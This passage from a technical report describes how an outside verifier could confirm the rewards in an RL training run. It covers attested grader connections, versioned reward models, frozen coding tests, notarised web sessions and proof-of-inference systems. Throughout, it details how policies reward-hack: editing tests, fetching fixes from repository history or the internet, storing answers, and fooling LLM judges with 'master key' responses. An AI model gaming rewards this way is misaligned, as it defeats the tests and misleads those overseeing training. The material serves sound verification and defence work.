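Their defence ties the evidence to the connection that carries the data. When a trainer opens a TLS connection to a grader server, it picks a secret number x and sends gˣ. The grader picks y and replies with gʸ, and both sides can then compute gˣʸ, from which they derive the encryption keys. An eavesdropper who sees gˣ and gʸ has no practical way to do so. In the mutual version of the scheme, attestation runs alongside this exchange:

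1. The trainer's environment produces a quote that contains a hash of gˣ and a label marking it as the client's.
2. The grader checks that hash against the gˣ that it actually received.
3. The grader produces its own quote, which covers gʸ and the trainer's hash.
4. The trainer checks this quote against the gʸ that it received, and sends no episodes until the check passes.

A machine in the middle would have to substitute its own value for gʸ, and no approved grader would attest to that value. The labels prevent anyone from passing off a grader's quote as a trainer's. Both protections assume that the approved software attests only to values that the protected machine generated itself.

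Each side also needs a way to determine which measurements to accept. The trainer's and grader's programs can't each contain the other's hash, because each hash would depend on the other. A run manifest avoids this problem by listing the launch measurements of all the roles. Every machine loads the manifest after launch and adds the manifest's hash to a run-time register. Each machine then checks that its peer has an approved launch measurement and the same run manifest.

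Engineers still disagree about how to build attested connections. In *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, an Internet Engineering Task Force draft, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) put the evidence inside the opening exchange, or handshake, and keep the key that identifies each machine inside its protected environment. In a competing draft, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) argue that attesting during the handshake lets an attacker make a client accept evidence from a different machine, and they advise attesting afterward. They modelled seven ways of tying evidence to the handshake in an automated protocol checker and found all seven insecure. One of the resulting vulnerabilities has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

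Their models cover only connections in which the server alone authenticates itself, and they assume the attacker may have obtained a private key that measured software shouldn't leak from the protected machine. A training cluster can still follow their advice with little extra work, because its connections may last for days and it has to attest repeatedly anyway. In Gu and colleagues' scheme, refreshing the encryption keys on an open connection doesn't refresh the attestation. If a grader loads a new rubric while the connection is open, the trainer's approval still refers to the old one. The grader should therefore close its connections whenever its manifest changes, so that every peer has to check it again.

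Connections protect data only in transit. A data buffer like the one in LEGO-RL stores rewards between the scorer and the trainer, and an operator could edit them there if the buffer runs on an unprotected machine. Signed scores, as in step 6 of the binding procedure, can still be checked in storage, but detecting missing scores requires a log of all episodes and updates.

Moving policy weights between protected machines is slower than between unprotected ones. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* explains that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so the data has to pass through the processor's memory. It measures about 10 GB per second for encrypted copies between processor and GPU. A policy of 200 billion parameters at two bytes each is 400 GB, which eight GPUs copying in parallel would need about five seconds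 to send out and another five to load at the other end. Over 500 updates, this adds less than an hour and a half if the network keeps up. The benchmark did not measure transfers between machines, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

### When the reward model changes during the run

Developers sometimes retrain a reward model partway through a run because the policy's answers have drifted from those that raters originally compared. Suppose the example run does this after updates 100, 200, 300 and 400. For each new version, the log must record the hash of the weights, the hashes of the comparisons and training program that produced them, and exactly when the new version took over.

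The takeover point matters because two versions may use different scales. Suppose the new version scores everything 0.3 higher, and the policy writes four equally good answers that the old version would score 0.5. If the change happens halfway through the group, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, and training pushes the policy towards the last two answers even though they are no better. An asynchronous trainer makes such mixtures more likely, so the program should assign one version to each group and record which one it used.

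Before launch, the developer can commit to running a specified program every 100 updates that continues training the reward model from its current weights, using all the comparisons gathered since the last retraining. This commitment is useful, but it doesn't determine the later reward models, because the comparisons don't exist yet and will depend on what the policy writes. A regulator who has tested the original reward model for product bias must therefore test the four later versions too.

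Retraining should also run in a trusted execution environment that signs every result, including those the developer does not install. Otherwise the developer could train ten candidates and install the one that most favours its own products, just as it could when choosing a checkpoint.

### When a newer grader replaces the old one

A developer may have to replace a grader because the policy has learned to fool it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes "master key" responses that make various graders accept wrong answers. If the policy finds such a response partway through training, training will reinforce it until somebody changes the grader. A developer that has promised to keep the grader's hash fixed must break that promise or continue training with a flawed reward.

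It could instead promise to use only graders signed by a particular key. Before the run, a verifier learns much less from this promise than from a fixed hash. With a fixed hash, the verifier can study the grader that will produce the scores. A signature rule allows anything the key's holder signs later, including a grader with a different rubric, so it mainly establishes who will choose the grader. After the run, the difference almost disappears if measured code has logged every version it loaded, because the verifier then has exact hashes in both cases.

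A signature rule by itself also lets the developer go back to an old version, or run two at once and send each question to whichever will give the score the developer prefers. The measured program should therefore run one version at a time and refuse any with a lower version number than the last one it ran.

Publishing each version narrows the rule further, and a commercial service already does something like this. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a hosted inference service that publishes its accepted measurements as signed releases. On AMD machines, customer-side software installs a release only after checking a signature that ties it to Cohere's release process and a public log. Cohere also makes the code open and the builds reproducible, so a customer can trace a measurement back to source. The service doesn't grade training episodes, however. Cohere's list of what the evidence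 covers includes the firmware, kernel, inference workload and container policy, but doesn't name the model's weights, which a claim about rewards would have to include.

For the example run, the developer could promise to enter every grader version in a public log two days before its first use and to have an outside auditor sign it. Two days is enough to compare rubrics and rerun a set of test episodes, but probably not to study fully what the new grader favours. The developer could keep an emergency exception for replacing a fooled grader at once, provided that the log marks every episode scored under the exception.

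### When another model writes the rubrics

If the policy attempts each open-ended question eight times, the grader's 300,000 episodes come from 37,500 questions. A developer may want another model to write a separate rubric for each question, because the criteria for a good answer about tax law differ from those for a good poem. As with tasks that a model writes during the run, the developer can hash the model before launch but not the rubrics it will write.

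The program must log a hash of each question together with its rubric before the policy's first attempt. Otherwise the rubric's writer might see the answers and fit the rubric to them. The grader must use the same rubric for all eight attempts, and its signed score should include the rubric's hash.

The 37,500 hashes take up 1.8 MB. The program can also combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one hash is left. If that hash is in a register, the developer can prove that a particular rubric was on the list by revealing 16 other hashes, or 768 bytes, without disclosing the other rubrics.

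Fixing the writer in advance establishes how the rubrics were produced, which is a weaker guarantee than fixing their text. An operator who can restart the writer could keep generating rubrics until a convenient one appears, so measured code should accept the first output or log every one. A reviewer also has to read some of the rubrics. As with transcripts, a clean sample only limits how many bad ones could remain. If 300 random rubrics contain none that reward the developer's products, up to 375 such rubrics could still exist at the same 95% confidence.

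### Proofs that don't depend on the hardware

The methods described so far rely on the processor's signing keys, which researchers have managed to extract. Liao and colleagues attach a cryptographic proof to each score that doesn't need those keys. Their experiments show that such a proof must be carefully tied to the score's request and model. A generic proof of a model's computation stayed valid after six kinds of substitution in the fields meant to make this link. Their own checks rejected every substitution they tried.

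According to the grant-evaluation design, such proofs are computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. Liao and colleagues tested reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on inputs of 128 to 1,024 tokens. Each proof took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds to generate and took an auditor 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to check. At those speeds, one prover would need between 86 days and almost a year to prove all 150,000 reward-model scores in the example run.

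Proving a random sample of 3,000 scores would take two to seven days. The developer would have to commit to every score before the verifier picks the sample. The developer would also have to train with the converted, fixed-point reward model. If the run used the original, the proofs would be about a model that sometimes prefers a different answer than the original does.

### The cost of confidential grading

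Running graders inside trusted execution environments adds much less overhead, but graders are an unfavourable case because they read long episodes and write short verdicts. The Blackwell benchmark, from the vendor Confidential.ai, found that well-configured confidential inference loses about 1–3% of throughput, against 30–40% with stock software, but the lower figure is for long outputs. With 1,024 tokens in, an eight-GPU server lost 1.1% with 2,048 tokens out and 14.4% with 256 out. Most of the loss occurs while the model reads its input, when the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data.

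How the developer divides the model among GPUs also matters. A 397-billion-parameter model with no attention layer split across GPUs lost 11.1% with inputs of 4,000 tokens but only 1.9% with inputs of 32,000. This arrangement looks clearly better for graders that read long agent transcripts.

On older hardware, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found throughput gaps of 11.5–20.2% under sustained load. They divide the gap by the confidential throughput, while the Blackwell benchmark divides it by the ordinary throughput. Calculated their way, the Blackwell figure of 14.4% becomes 16.8%, so the two studies roughly agree. At that rate, a grading job that normally takes 1,000 GPU-hours would take about 1,170. Wang and colleagues tested with Secure Boot disabled and do not claim that the configuration was fully secure.

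For the trainer, the Blackwell benchmark reports an overhead of 10–13% on a single machine with eight GPUs. Neither study reports how long attestation and start-up take, so the delay from replacing a grader mid-run remains unknown.

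## Fixing task environments and their tests

The example run uses tests hidden from the policy to score 400,000 of its episodes, eight attempts at each of 50,000 coding tasks. These tests are easier to attest than a grader because a reviewer can read their code and run it again. But their results also depend on the installed software, the time limit, and anything the policy did to the machine beforehand, so the developer has to fix these conditions too.

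Harbor, a framework for running AI agents on tasks inside containers (isolated bundles of software), has a typical task format. Its *Overview* describes a task as a folder with an instruction, a recipe for building the container, a reference solution, and a test script that writes a numeric reward to a file. According to Meridian Labs' *Task Format*, a settings file adds timeouts, environment variables, and limits on processor, memory and GPU use.

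### The manifest

The manifest for this part of the run needs one entry per task.

| Part | What the entry records | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | Digest (hash) of the built image | The host's kernel and processor |
| Task files | Hash of the instruction and starting code | How the agent program presents them |
| Hidden tests | Hash of the test files, stored apart from the image | Results that depend on timing |
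| Grading tools | Hashes of the test runner and compilers | Anything they download while running |
| Agent program | Hash of the program that carries out the policy's commands | Settings it reads at start, unless hashed too |
| Random seeds | The rule that produces them | The order in which parallel processes finish |
| Limits | Seconds, processor cores, memory | How much work a machine does in a second |
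| Network rules | Permitted hosts | What those hosts send back |

The developer signs the whole list, and measured code adds the list's hash to a run-time register before the first update. Harbor's *Publishing a dataset* describes a simple version of this list, a file that gives each task's name and the SHA-256 hash of its archive. The publishing command automatically refreshes the hashes of local tasks, and software from Meridian Labs that loads these tasks takes the latest version unless the user asks for a particular hash. Those defaults suit people who maintain a benchmark, but for a training run, an outsider needs a copy of the signed list before training starts.

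A developer may not be able to reconstruct the list afterwards. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for production training, acknowledges that its available records don't include a complete list of source versions and image digests for each workload.

Container recipes often install whatever version of a package is current, so the same recipe can give a different image next month. Hashing the recipe therefore doesn't fix the image. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) tried to build images from 2,000 GitHub repositories that had container recipes. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those gave an identical one when rebuilt. Better build settings helped, but 78.7% of the buildable recipes still gave varying images. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) compares rebuilt images with their originals and reports no matching hashes. Only 573 of 1,096 rebuilt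 images had the same packages as their originals, even ignoring versions.

This undermines the usual outside check of rebuilding from source and comparing hashes. The developer could instead run the builder in a trusted execution environment and have it sign the hash of the recipe and the digest of the image it produced. Some environments don't have a recipe. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes how agents in DeepSeek's training system build environments interactively and save them as disk snapshots. A snapshot's digest identifies it, but only a log of the building session could show how it was built.

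Checking complete images also takes time. *LEGO-RL* fetches parts of an image only when a sandbox needs them, which cut network traffic for 100 task images from 21.6 GB to 1.59 GB. A program that hashed every image in full before starting it would lose that saving. To preserve it, the manifest can list a hash for each part, so the program can check each part as it arrives.

Time and memory limits matter because an attempt that exceeds them usually earns nothing. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure settings can move benchmark scores by several percentage points. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, responded by first running tasks with generous resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the results. A developer should do this on the confidential machines the run will use, since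 a limit that is sufficient on ordinary servers may be too low there.

### Seeds

Fixing the random seeds makes a test repeatable, but it can also make it predictable. An audit described below found a solution that recognised the test's seeds and returned stored answers. The developer can avoid this by committing to a rule and hiding its key. Measured code generates a random key k before the run, and the manifest includes H(k). The seed for the group of eight attempts numbered g is then

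s_g = H(k ‖ g)

All eight attempts use the same random inputs, which the policy can't predict. When the run ends, the developer reveals k, and anyone can check it against H(k) and recompute every seed.

Fixing the random seeds will not make episodes repeatable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at coding tasks and found that a model's pass rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run. Some variation remained at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely token. An auditor therefore can't expect the same solutions from rerunning the policy, but can rerun the frozen tests on saved solutions and compare the rewards with those in the log.

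### Adding the tests last

Putting the tests in the container image would let one digest cover everything, but the policy could then edit the tests, or read them and write code that handles only the tested inputs. Before *LEGO-RL* added defences, the policy edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%. *Train What You Deploy* therefore adds the final test from outside only after the agent has exited, runs it, and then deletes it.

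Adding tests after the agent finishes doesn't help if the agent has already changed the tools that run them. In *Avalon-M1*, agents have administrator rights inside their sandbox and could replace a compiler or a system library. Hashing the tools from inside the sandbox would not reliably detect this, because the agent could have replaced the hashing program too. *Avalon-M1* instead compares fingerprints taken from outside the sandbox before and after the agent's work. A trusted execution environment protects its contents from an outside operator, but here the agent runs its commands inside. The measured program that controls grading therefore needs its own protected machine, or at least a strong barrier between itself and the sandbox.

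Grading in a second container avoids most of this. Harbor (2026) added the option in May, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same practice in training. The procedure for the example run could be:

1. The measured program starts a fresh container from the image named in the manifest.
2. It runs the task's check of its own starting state. If that fails, it discards the episode and logs a reason.
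3. The policy works until it finishes or reaches a limit.
4. The program copies the policy's changes to the code into a second, clean container.
5. It adds the hidden tests, checks their hash and runs them.
6. It signs the reward with the hashes of the manifest entry, the copied changes and the test output.

Only copied files reach the clean container, so this method doesn't work for a task whose result is a running server unless the test can restart the server. A clean container also can't remove anything hidden in the solution itself, such as a table of stored answers.

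### Frozen environments with the wrong reward

Even if all of this works, the rewards can still be wrong. *Train What You Deploy* marked 6.9% of environments invalid, and most of those failed the test of their own starting state. At that rate, 3,450 of the example run's 50,000 tasks would be invalid, affecting 27,600 episodes. A task that no attempt can pass mainly wastes computing time, because its eight attempts get equal rewards, which don't change the policy. An environment that fails only for some attempts is worse, because the training step treats a false zero as a real failure.

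*LEGO-RL* tabulates six ways in which the reward came apart from the task. The rates date from before the remedies.

| Fault | Rate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reads the repository's history, which contains the fix | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history until grading |
| Policy downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | A firewall that the policy can't change |
| Policy edits test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold tests until grading; undo edits to them |
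| Grading script applies the reference fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |
| Grading needs the network | Not measured | Package everything that grading needs |
| Incomplete build of the repository | Not measured | Report a failed setup, not a reward of zero |

The problem in the first row arises because developers usually make these tasks by copying a public project with its full history and resetting it to a version from before the fix. As *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains, the fix may still be in the copy. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models found fixes in the project history, leftover build files and duplicate source folders. The digest of such an image correctly shows that every episode used the same container, even though that container leaks the fix.

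A grading script that applies the reference fix also only wastes computing time, because every attempt passes. The policy's own shortcuts do more damage because they raise only some of the rewards in a group. *LEGO-RL* addresses the faults found in its experiments but doesn't claim that its remedies stop every exploit.

### How often wrong solutions pass

Even without leaks, a test suite can accept a wrong solution. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often this happens, first in June and then, with corrections, in November. For each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects, Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the tests, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. He asked it for up to three changes that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then ran the proposals it was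 confident in inside the task's own container.

A passing change might be a correct fix, so Rajan compared each one with the reference. If the text differed, he ran both on 6 to 12 inputs chosen by another model and compared the results. A task counted as hackable if its tests accepted a change that behaved differently from the reference. The June version had reported 14 hackable tasks, or 28.6%, but three of them had accepted only correct fixes, which left 11, or 22.4%.

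A newer attacking model raised the rate to 57.8%, averaged over three runs. The rate was 32.0% without the excerpt from the reference fix, which a policy in training wouldn't see either. The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. These figures are also rough because the 49 tasks come from only two projects and some changes that differ from the reference may be legitimate alternatives. The newer model's rate falls from 57.8% to 21.8% when counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions.

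Training data shows what policies actually submit, whereas an attack shows only what a test would accept. Rajan examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests and been selected for training an open coding model. On an input described in the bug report, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference. A language model reviewed those cases and judged 60 of the 873 solutions, or 6.9%, to be wrong. In two other public sets, the rates were 5.4% and 2.3%. No person labelled any of these cases, and the first set's rate would be as high as 10.5% by a second model's review.

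At these rates, if half of the example run's coding episodes pass, between 4,600 and 13,800 wrong solutions would earn full reward. Not all of them would be deliberate shortcuts. Seven of the nine wrong solutions in the third set were partial fixes or broke something else. The other two came from tasks whose tests covered only unrelated work, so a solution that ignored the bug earned full reward.

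The evidence on how much harm this does is mixed. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on short programming problems in which leaky tests changed held-out scores by 0.20 points, but he makes no claim of his own about training. *Avalon-M1* cites research in which models that learned to exploit production coding environments also misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. A small average difference in coding skill could come with a larger change in conduct, so the experiment on short problems doesn't settle the question.

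### Audits during training

The Avalon team audited its environments before launch and during training. It looked for sessions with more than one final result, counted crashes, searched commands and outputs for suspicious patterns, and checked whether many sessions had exactly the same score. It also rebuilt the submissions from the three best sessions in each environment. It confirmed each finding in the raw logs before changing anything.

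Of the 147 environments, 60 needed fixes because they showed the policy some form of the reference, often in error messages or feedback. Wrong grading or broken tasks affected 34, and in 16 a constant answer could earn much of the score. In one of these, printing an error for every input earned 75% of the best honest result, and 53 of 225 sessions ended on exactly that score.

When one shortcut was removed, the policy often found another. After the team removed the repository history from one set of tasks, the policy fetched the fix from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

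The team merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories during the run and added some environments partway through, so a manifest signed on the first day could not have described the environments in use on the last. The example run can handle this as it handles new graders, by logging each version and using one version for all eight attempts in a group. But the developer could also steer the policy by deleting tasks, for example by removing those that favour a rival's software library and calling them broken. Each removal should therefore come with a reason and a test run that demonstrates the fault.

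Freezing the tests can be the wrong remedy, because a policy can store the right outputs in a table when the inputs are public. One Avalon session did this and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest attempt, even though the environment already altered the inputs slightly. The team calls freshly generated test programs the complete fix. The manifest can then include the generator's hash and the seed rule instead of the tests, and the log can record a hash of each generated test.

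The developers of the Beam model use a language model that looks for signs of cheating after a solution passes its tests and can set the reward to zero. This check may catch shortcuts the tests miss, but it adds a grader to the reward path. If the example run did this, its developer would have to attest the grader too, and could no longer claim that hidden tests alone score its coding episodes.

### The attested objective is the test

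*SimHack* (2026) describes programming environments with a deliberate loophole. The reward is

r = 0.5·[the code compiles] + 3·[it passes the full tests or a weaker check]

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A solution that compiles and satisfies only the weaker check earns 3.5, the same as a correct one, and the training step can't tell them apart. In an ordinary coding environment the hidden tests are the weaker check, and there is often no stronger one to compare them with.

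A simple model shows where this can lead. Suppose that honest attempts at a task pass 30% of the time, and a shortcut that never does the task passes 90% of the time. If the policy takes the shortcut with probability p, its average reward is

J = 0.3(1 − p) + 0.9p

and the true rate of solved tasks is 0.3(1 − p). With p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the gradient with respect to z is 0.6p(1 − p). It is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so training always favours the shortcut. At p = 0.01, the reward is about 0.31 and the policy solves almost 30% of its attempts. At p = 0.99, the reward is about 0.89 and it solves 0.3%. The gradient is 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.01, so a shortcut that is rare when auditors inspect the first updates can spread quickly later. Every hash in the manifest would match throughout.

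The hashes establish which tests ran, in which container and under which limits. They attest that the objective was to pass those tests. The developer may have intended the policy to learn to fix bugs, but whether the tests reward that is a content claim.

Even the intention can be unclear. In 15 of the cases that Rajan's reviewer judged harmless, the policy's solution followed the bug report more closely than the reference fix did. A reviewer would first have to decide whether the report or the reference fix defined the task.

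### How far review scales

Tests are code, so the developer can publish them and let outsiders judge what they reward, which is an advantage over reward models. Publishing them before the run might let the policy find them online, so the developer should commit to their hashes first and release the files after the run. Once the files are public, the developer can no longer rely on those tasks being hidden from later models.

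Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 33 minutes for each task in the set. At that pace, reading all 50,000 tasks in the example run would take about 27,600 hours, or roughly fifteen person-years. Even that might not be enough, because when Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, he found 23 that accepted wrong solutions.

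Review takes less work when many tasks share one test program. *Avalon-M1* lists 2.2 million training tasks in 147 environments, and where a single program grades a whole environment, reviewers need to read that program only once. Coding tasks drawn from real projects, however, usually each have their own tests. Careful design also helps. An attacking agent given an hour per task beat none of 61 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, whose graders check scientific results.

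Sampling can show how common the problem is without finding every case. At the same pace, one reviewer could check 300 randomly chosen tasks in about a month. If 23% of them accepted wrong solutions, the 95% confidence interval for all 50,000 would be about 18% to 28%. That would be enough to reject a developer's claim that the tests are sound, but repairing the tests would still require finding each faulty one.

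Automatic checks can cover more episodes. Rajan's audit of 400 rewarded attempts in the third training set cost $2.51 in model fees, so checking all 400,000 coding episodes at that rate would cost about $2,500. His method needs a trusted reference solution for every task, and it misses wrong solutions that agree with the reference on the inputs it tries.

Repairs need the same checking as the original tests. In Rajan's experiment, language models wrote new tests to block known exploits, and 61.9% of those with a clear result failed on the correct fix. The model that judged the repairs classified seven tasks as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one. A developer that adds such tests during a run should first try each one on the reference solution and on the wrong solution it is meant to catch.

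The choice of attacker also matters. In Rajan's audit, the newer model hacked more than twice as many tasks as the older one. For the example run, the developer could let auditors use the final checkpoint to attack a random sample of tasks, because that model was trained for 500 updates to pass these particular tests.

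## Authenticating graders and websites reached over a network

An auditor can rerun frozen tests on a saved solution, but nobody can bring back a live website as it was when the policy visited it. In the example run, the policy attempts 12,500 tasks on live websites eight times each, and a model behind another company's API scores the resulting 100,000 episodes. The developer controls neither the pages nor the grader, so it can't hash either one before the run.

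Suppose a task is to find the cheapest refundable hotel room in a city for a given night. The policy opens a booking site, reads that a room costs €94 and gives that answer. The developer's program sends the transcript to the grader, which returns "9", and the program converts this to a reward of 0.9. Before accepting that reward, a verifier would want evidence that the site sent that page, that the grading company sent that score, and that the agreed model produced it. The developer can offer several kinds of evidence, of which its own log is the weakest.

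### Logs and signed replies

The log would hold a hash of each page, each request to the grader and each reply. If the developer chains the hashes and regularly gives the latest one to an outsider, it can't change an old entry unnoticed. But it can still write a false entry, for example by changing the grader's score from 4 to 9 before hashing the reply.

A developer can't prove what a website sent by saving the encrypted traffic. The site proves its identity to the client during the TLS handshake, but afterwards both sides use the same secret keys. The developer, as the client, could use those keys to encrypt and authenticate a page that the site never sent, and no outsider could tell it from a real one.

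A signature shows that a reply came from the service, because only the service holds the signing key. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) sets out a standard way to sign web requests and replies. The grading company should sign the score together with a hash of the request, so that the developer can't attach a good episode's score to a bad one. It should also number the replies it sends to each customer, so that gaps in the numbering reveal any scores the developer requested and then discarded.

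The signature is good evidence if the verifier distrusts the developer, who could not have produced it. It adds little if the verifier distrusts the grading company, since, as Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next*, a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating it should reveal. Websites are a bigger problem, because a booking site has little reason to sign pages for a stranger's training run.

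### Connections that end in an attested machine

If a site doesn't sign its responses, the developer can run a measured program in a trusted execution environment separate from the policy's sandbox. The program takes the policy's request, opens the TLS connection and checks the site's certificate. It decrypts the page in protected memory, then signs a hash of the request, the page and the time. The operator's network carries only encrypted data. If the operator redirects the connection to its own server, the certificate check fails.

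Zhang, Cecchetti and colleagues (2016) built such a system, *Town Crier*, on Intel's SGX. It fetched website data for blockchain programs, which can't open web pages themselves.

Reviewers of the measured program have to check which certificate authorities it trusts, because a developer that added its own authority could issue itself a certificate for the booking site. The program must also log every visit, so that the developer can't reload a page until a convenient version appears. Even then, the certificate only identifies whoever controls the domain name, and the site may show suspected bots a different price from the one it shows people.

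This evidence depends on the processor's signing keys, which researchers have extracted from real machines. The program can show that the grading company's server sent "9", but not which model produced it. The company would have to attest its own machines to show which model it used. Song points out that this limits the company to certain confidential GPUs and excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

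### Transcripts of encrypted sessions

Cryptographic protocols can convince a third party that a TLS session is authentic without special hardware or help from the site. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2020) describes one, and the open-source project TLSNotary develops another. In both, a second party, often called a notary, holds half of the client's secrets.

The key exchange is the one that the trainer and grader used, except that the client and notary split the client's secret number:

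1. The client picks a secret number a, and the notary picks b.
2. The client multiplies gᵃ by gᵇ and sends the site the result, gᵃ⁺ᵇ. The site sees nothing unusual.
3. The site replies with gʸ. The client computes gᵃʸ and the notary computes gᵇʸ. The session's secret is the product of the two, so neither knows it alone.
4. The client and notary derive the session keys through a joint computation that leaves each with only a share of the key that authenticates pages.
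5. When the encrypted page arrives, the client sends the notary a commitment to it, such as a hash. Only then does the notary release its share.

The client can't forge a page before step 5 because it lacks half of the key, and it can't alter the page afterwards because it has already committed to that page. The notary never sees the page. The client can later reveal all of it or only one part, such as the price.

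The notary has to be someone other than the developer, because the two could forge any transcript if they colluded. A regulator or audit firm would therefore have to keep a server online during every browsing episode. Also, only people who trust the notary would have reason to believe the transcripts.

Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchains, acquired Town Crier in 2018 and DECO in 2020. TLSNotary remains an open project with support from the Ethereum Foundation. Its documentation has listed support for TLS 1.2, the older of the two versions in common use, with TLS 1.3 planned.

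According to estimates in the same documentation, made before a 2025 upgrade, the client uploads about 25 MB extra per session, plus 10 MB for each kilobyte sent and 40 KB for each kilobyte received. These proportions suit browsing, where the client sends little and receives a lot. Fetching a 100 KB page with a 1 KB request would add about 39 MB of upload. In grading, the client sends more than it receives, because the request contains the whole episode. A transcript of 16,000 tokens is roughly 65 KB of text, so sending one to the grader would add around 675 MB, and sending all 100,000 would add close to 70 TB. A signature from the grading company would add far less data.

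### Models that change behind a fixed name

Neither a signature nor a transcript identifies the model that answered, and versions of the same model can perform differently. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. A developer who requested GPT-4 by its undated name would have moved from one version to the other without changing anything.

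Companies that host open models can also serve something different from the published weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) statistically compared answers from 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta released. Eleven endpoints gave a different distribution of answers. A difference doesn't prove bad faith, because lower numerical precision or a software fault would also produce one.

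Song lists substitutions that save a provider money. The provider can send requests to a smaller or older model when it is busy, reduce precision, drop earlier parts of a long context, lower the reasoning effort, or return a cached answer to a similar request. A hidden system prompt could matter more for the example run. If the grading company adds an instruction that favours its own travel service, the reward changes even though the model's weights stay the same.

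The developer can watch for changes in the grader by regrading a set of saved episodes after every few updates. It should look for reversed preferences between two attempts at the same task rather than a change in the average score, because adding the same amount to all eight scores in a group doesn't affect training. If an unchanged grader reverses 5% of its preferences when asked twice, 400 saved pairs would produce about 20 reversals, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so 40 would be a strong sign of change. Cached scores would defeat this test, so the developer should make small, irrelevant edits to the saved episodes each time.

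Such tests can detect a careless provider more easily than a determined one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests using only the text of the answers have difficulty detecting subtle substitutions and providers that swap the model on only some requests.

### How FlashProve ties a reply to a model

A cryptographic proof of inference would identify the model without relying on the provider's honesty or on a chip's signing key. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that produces such proofs. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

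The provider first converts the model to integer arithmetic, because a proof needs exactly one correct result for each step and ordinary floating-point results can differ slightly with the hardware or the other requests in a batch. It then encodes the weights so that even a small change alters a large share of the entries, and publishes a commitment to the encoded copy, which is a short fingerprint built from a tree of hashes. A few random spot checks can therefore expose tampering.

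For each request, the provider runs the integer model and commits to the intermediate results. It then has to prove that each step follows from the previous one. Most of the steps are multiplications of large matrices, and checking a product is much easier than computing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple test for this in the 1970s. To check a claim that C = AB, pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. For example:

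A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50], r = (1, 2)

Br = (17, 23), so A(Br) = (63, 143), and Cr = (63, 143)

If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. For matrices with n rows and columns, the test takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for computing the product the usual way. When r comes from a very large range, a false product will almost certainly fail. FlashProve's checks are more elaborate, but they also rely on checking a result taking less work than computing it. The random values come from hashing everything the provider has already committed to, so the provider can't design a false result around them.

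A verifier needs the model's fingerprint, the request, the reply and the proof. If the provider used other weights, or if anyone changed a word of the episode or the score, the check fails. The proof reveals nothing about the weights. But Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the verifier must get the fingerprint from a trusted party, because the provider could otherwise supply one for a cheaper model.

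Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token. According to Help Net Security, the prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. On average, the prover used about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a common serving program, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider must repeat it.

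These proofs are recent and the code is experimental. The team used the proof assistant Lean to verify the protocol's mathematical guarantees. The guarantees cover a slow verifier written in Lean but not the fast C++ verifier, though the two agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security notes that someone still has to check by hand that the paper, the Lean statements and the running code all describe the same system.

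### What the grader reads

The provider has to prove the grader's computation on everything it reads, as well as on the score. Each token's result depends on all the tokens before it, so if the proof skipped the episode, the provider could compute the score from a different one. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a competing proof system, found that the work of proving depends on the total length and hardly at all on the split between prompt and reply.

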